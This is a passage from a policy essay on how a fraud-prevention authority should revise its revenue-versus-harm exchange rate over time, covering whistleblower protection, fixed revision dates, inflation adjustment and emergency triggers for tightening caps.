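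Employees will often know about evasion before an inspector does, but an authority should not have to rely on leaks to journalists. It could protect and reward staff who report that a company is using a rate other than the one decided, and require a named executive to sign the figures.

### A fixed date for changing the rate

The authority should announce from the start when it will revise the decision, and should revise some parts more often than others. Scammers change their methods within weeks, so the detection rules and the examples for labellers need constant updating. Costs change as classifiers improve, so the authority might repeat the revenue trial every year. People's views about how much revenue is worth giving up to protect a fraud victim's savings probably change slowly, so a survey every three or four years should be enough for the rate.

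A fixed date makes it harder for a minister to tighten a threshold just before an election, or for a company to get it loosened after a bad quarter. The date should not fall in an election campaign. The old rate should stay in force, adjusted for inflation, until the authority adopts a new one. If the old rate lapsed on that date, the company could get a rate of zero by delaying the survey with a lawsuit. Without the adjustment, inflation of 3% a year would cut the value of a $10 rate by more than a tenth in four years.

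If an authority lowers the cap every time a platform does better, the platform has a reason to hold back improvements, because each one brings a harder target. A harm price that stays the same for four years avoids this.

The authority should be able to act early in an emergency, under conditions it has written down in advance. One condition might be that sampled fraud stays above the cap for two quarters in a row. Another might be that bank losses rise by half while sampled fraud stays flat. In either case the authority could tighten the cap or correct the harm measure at once, but it would not change the exchange rate until the public had answered the question again.
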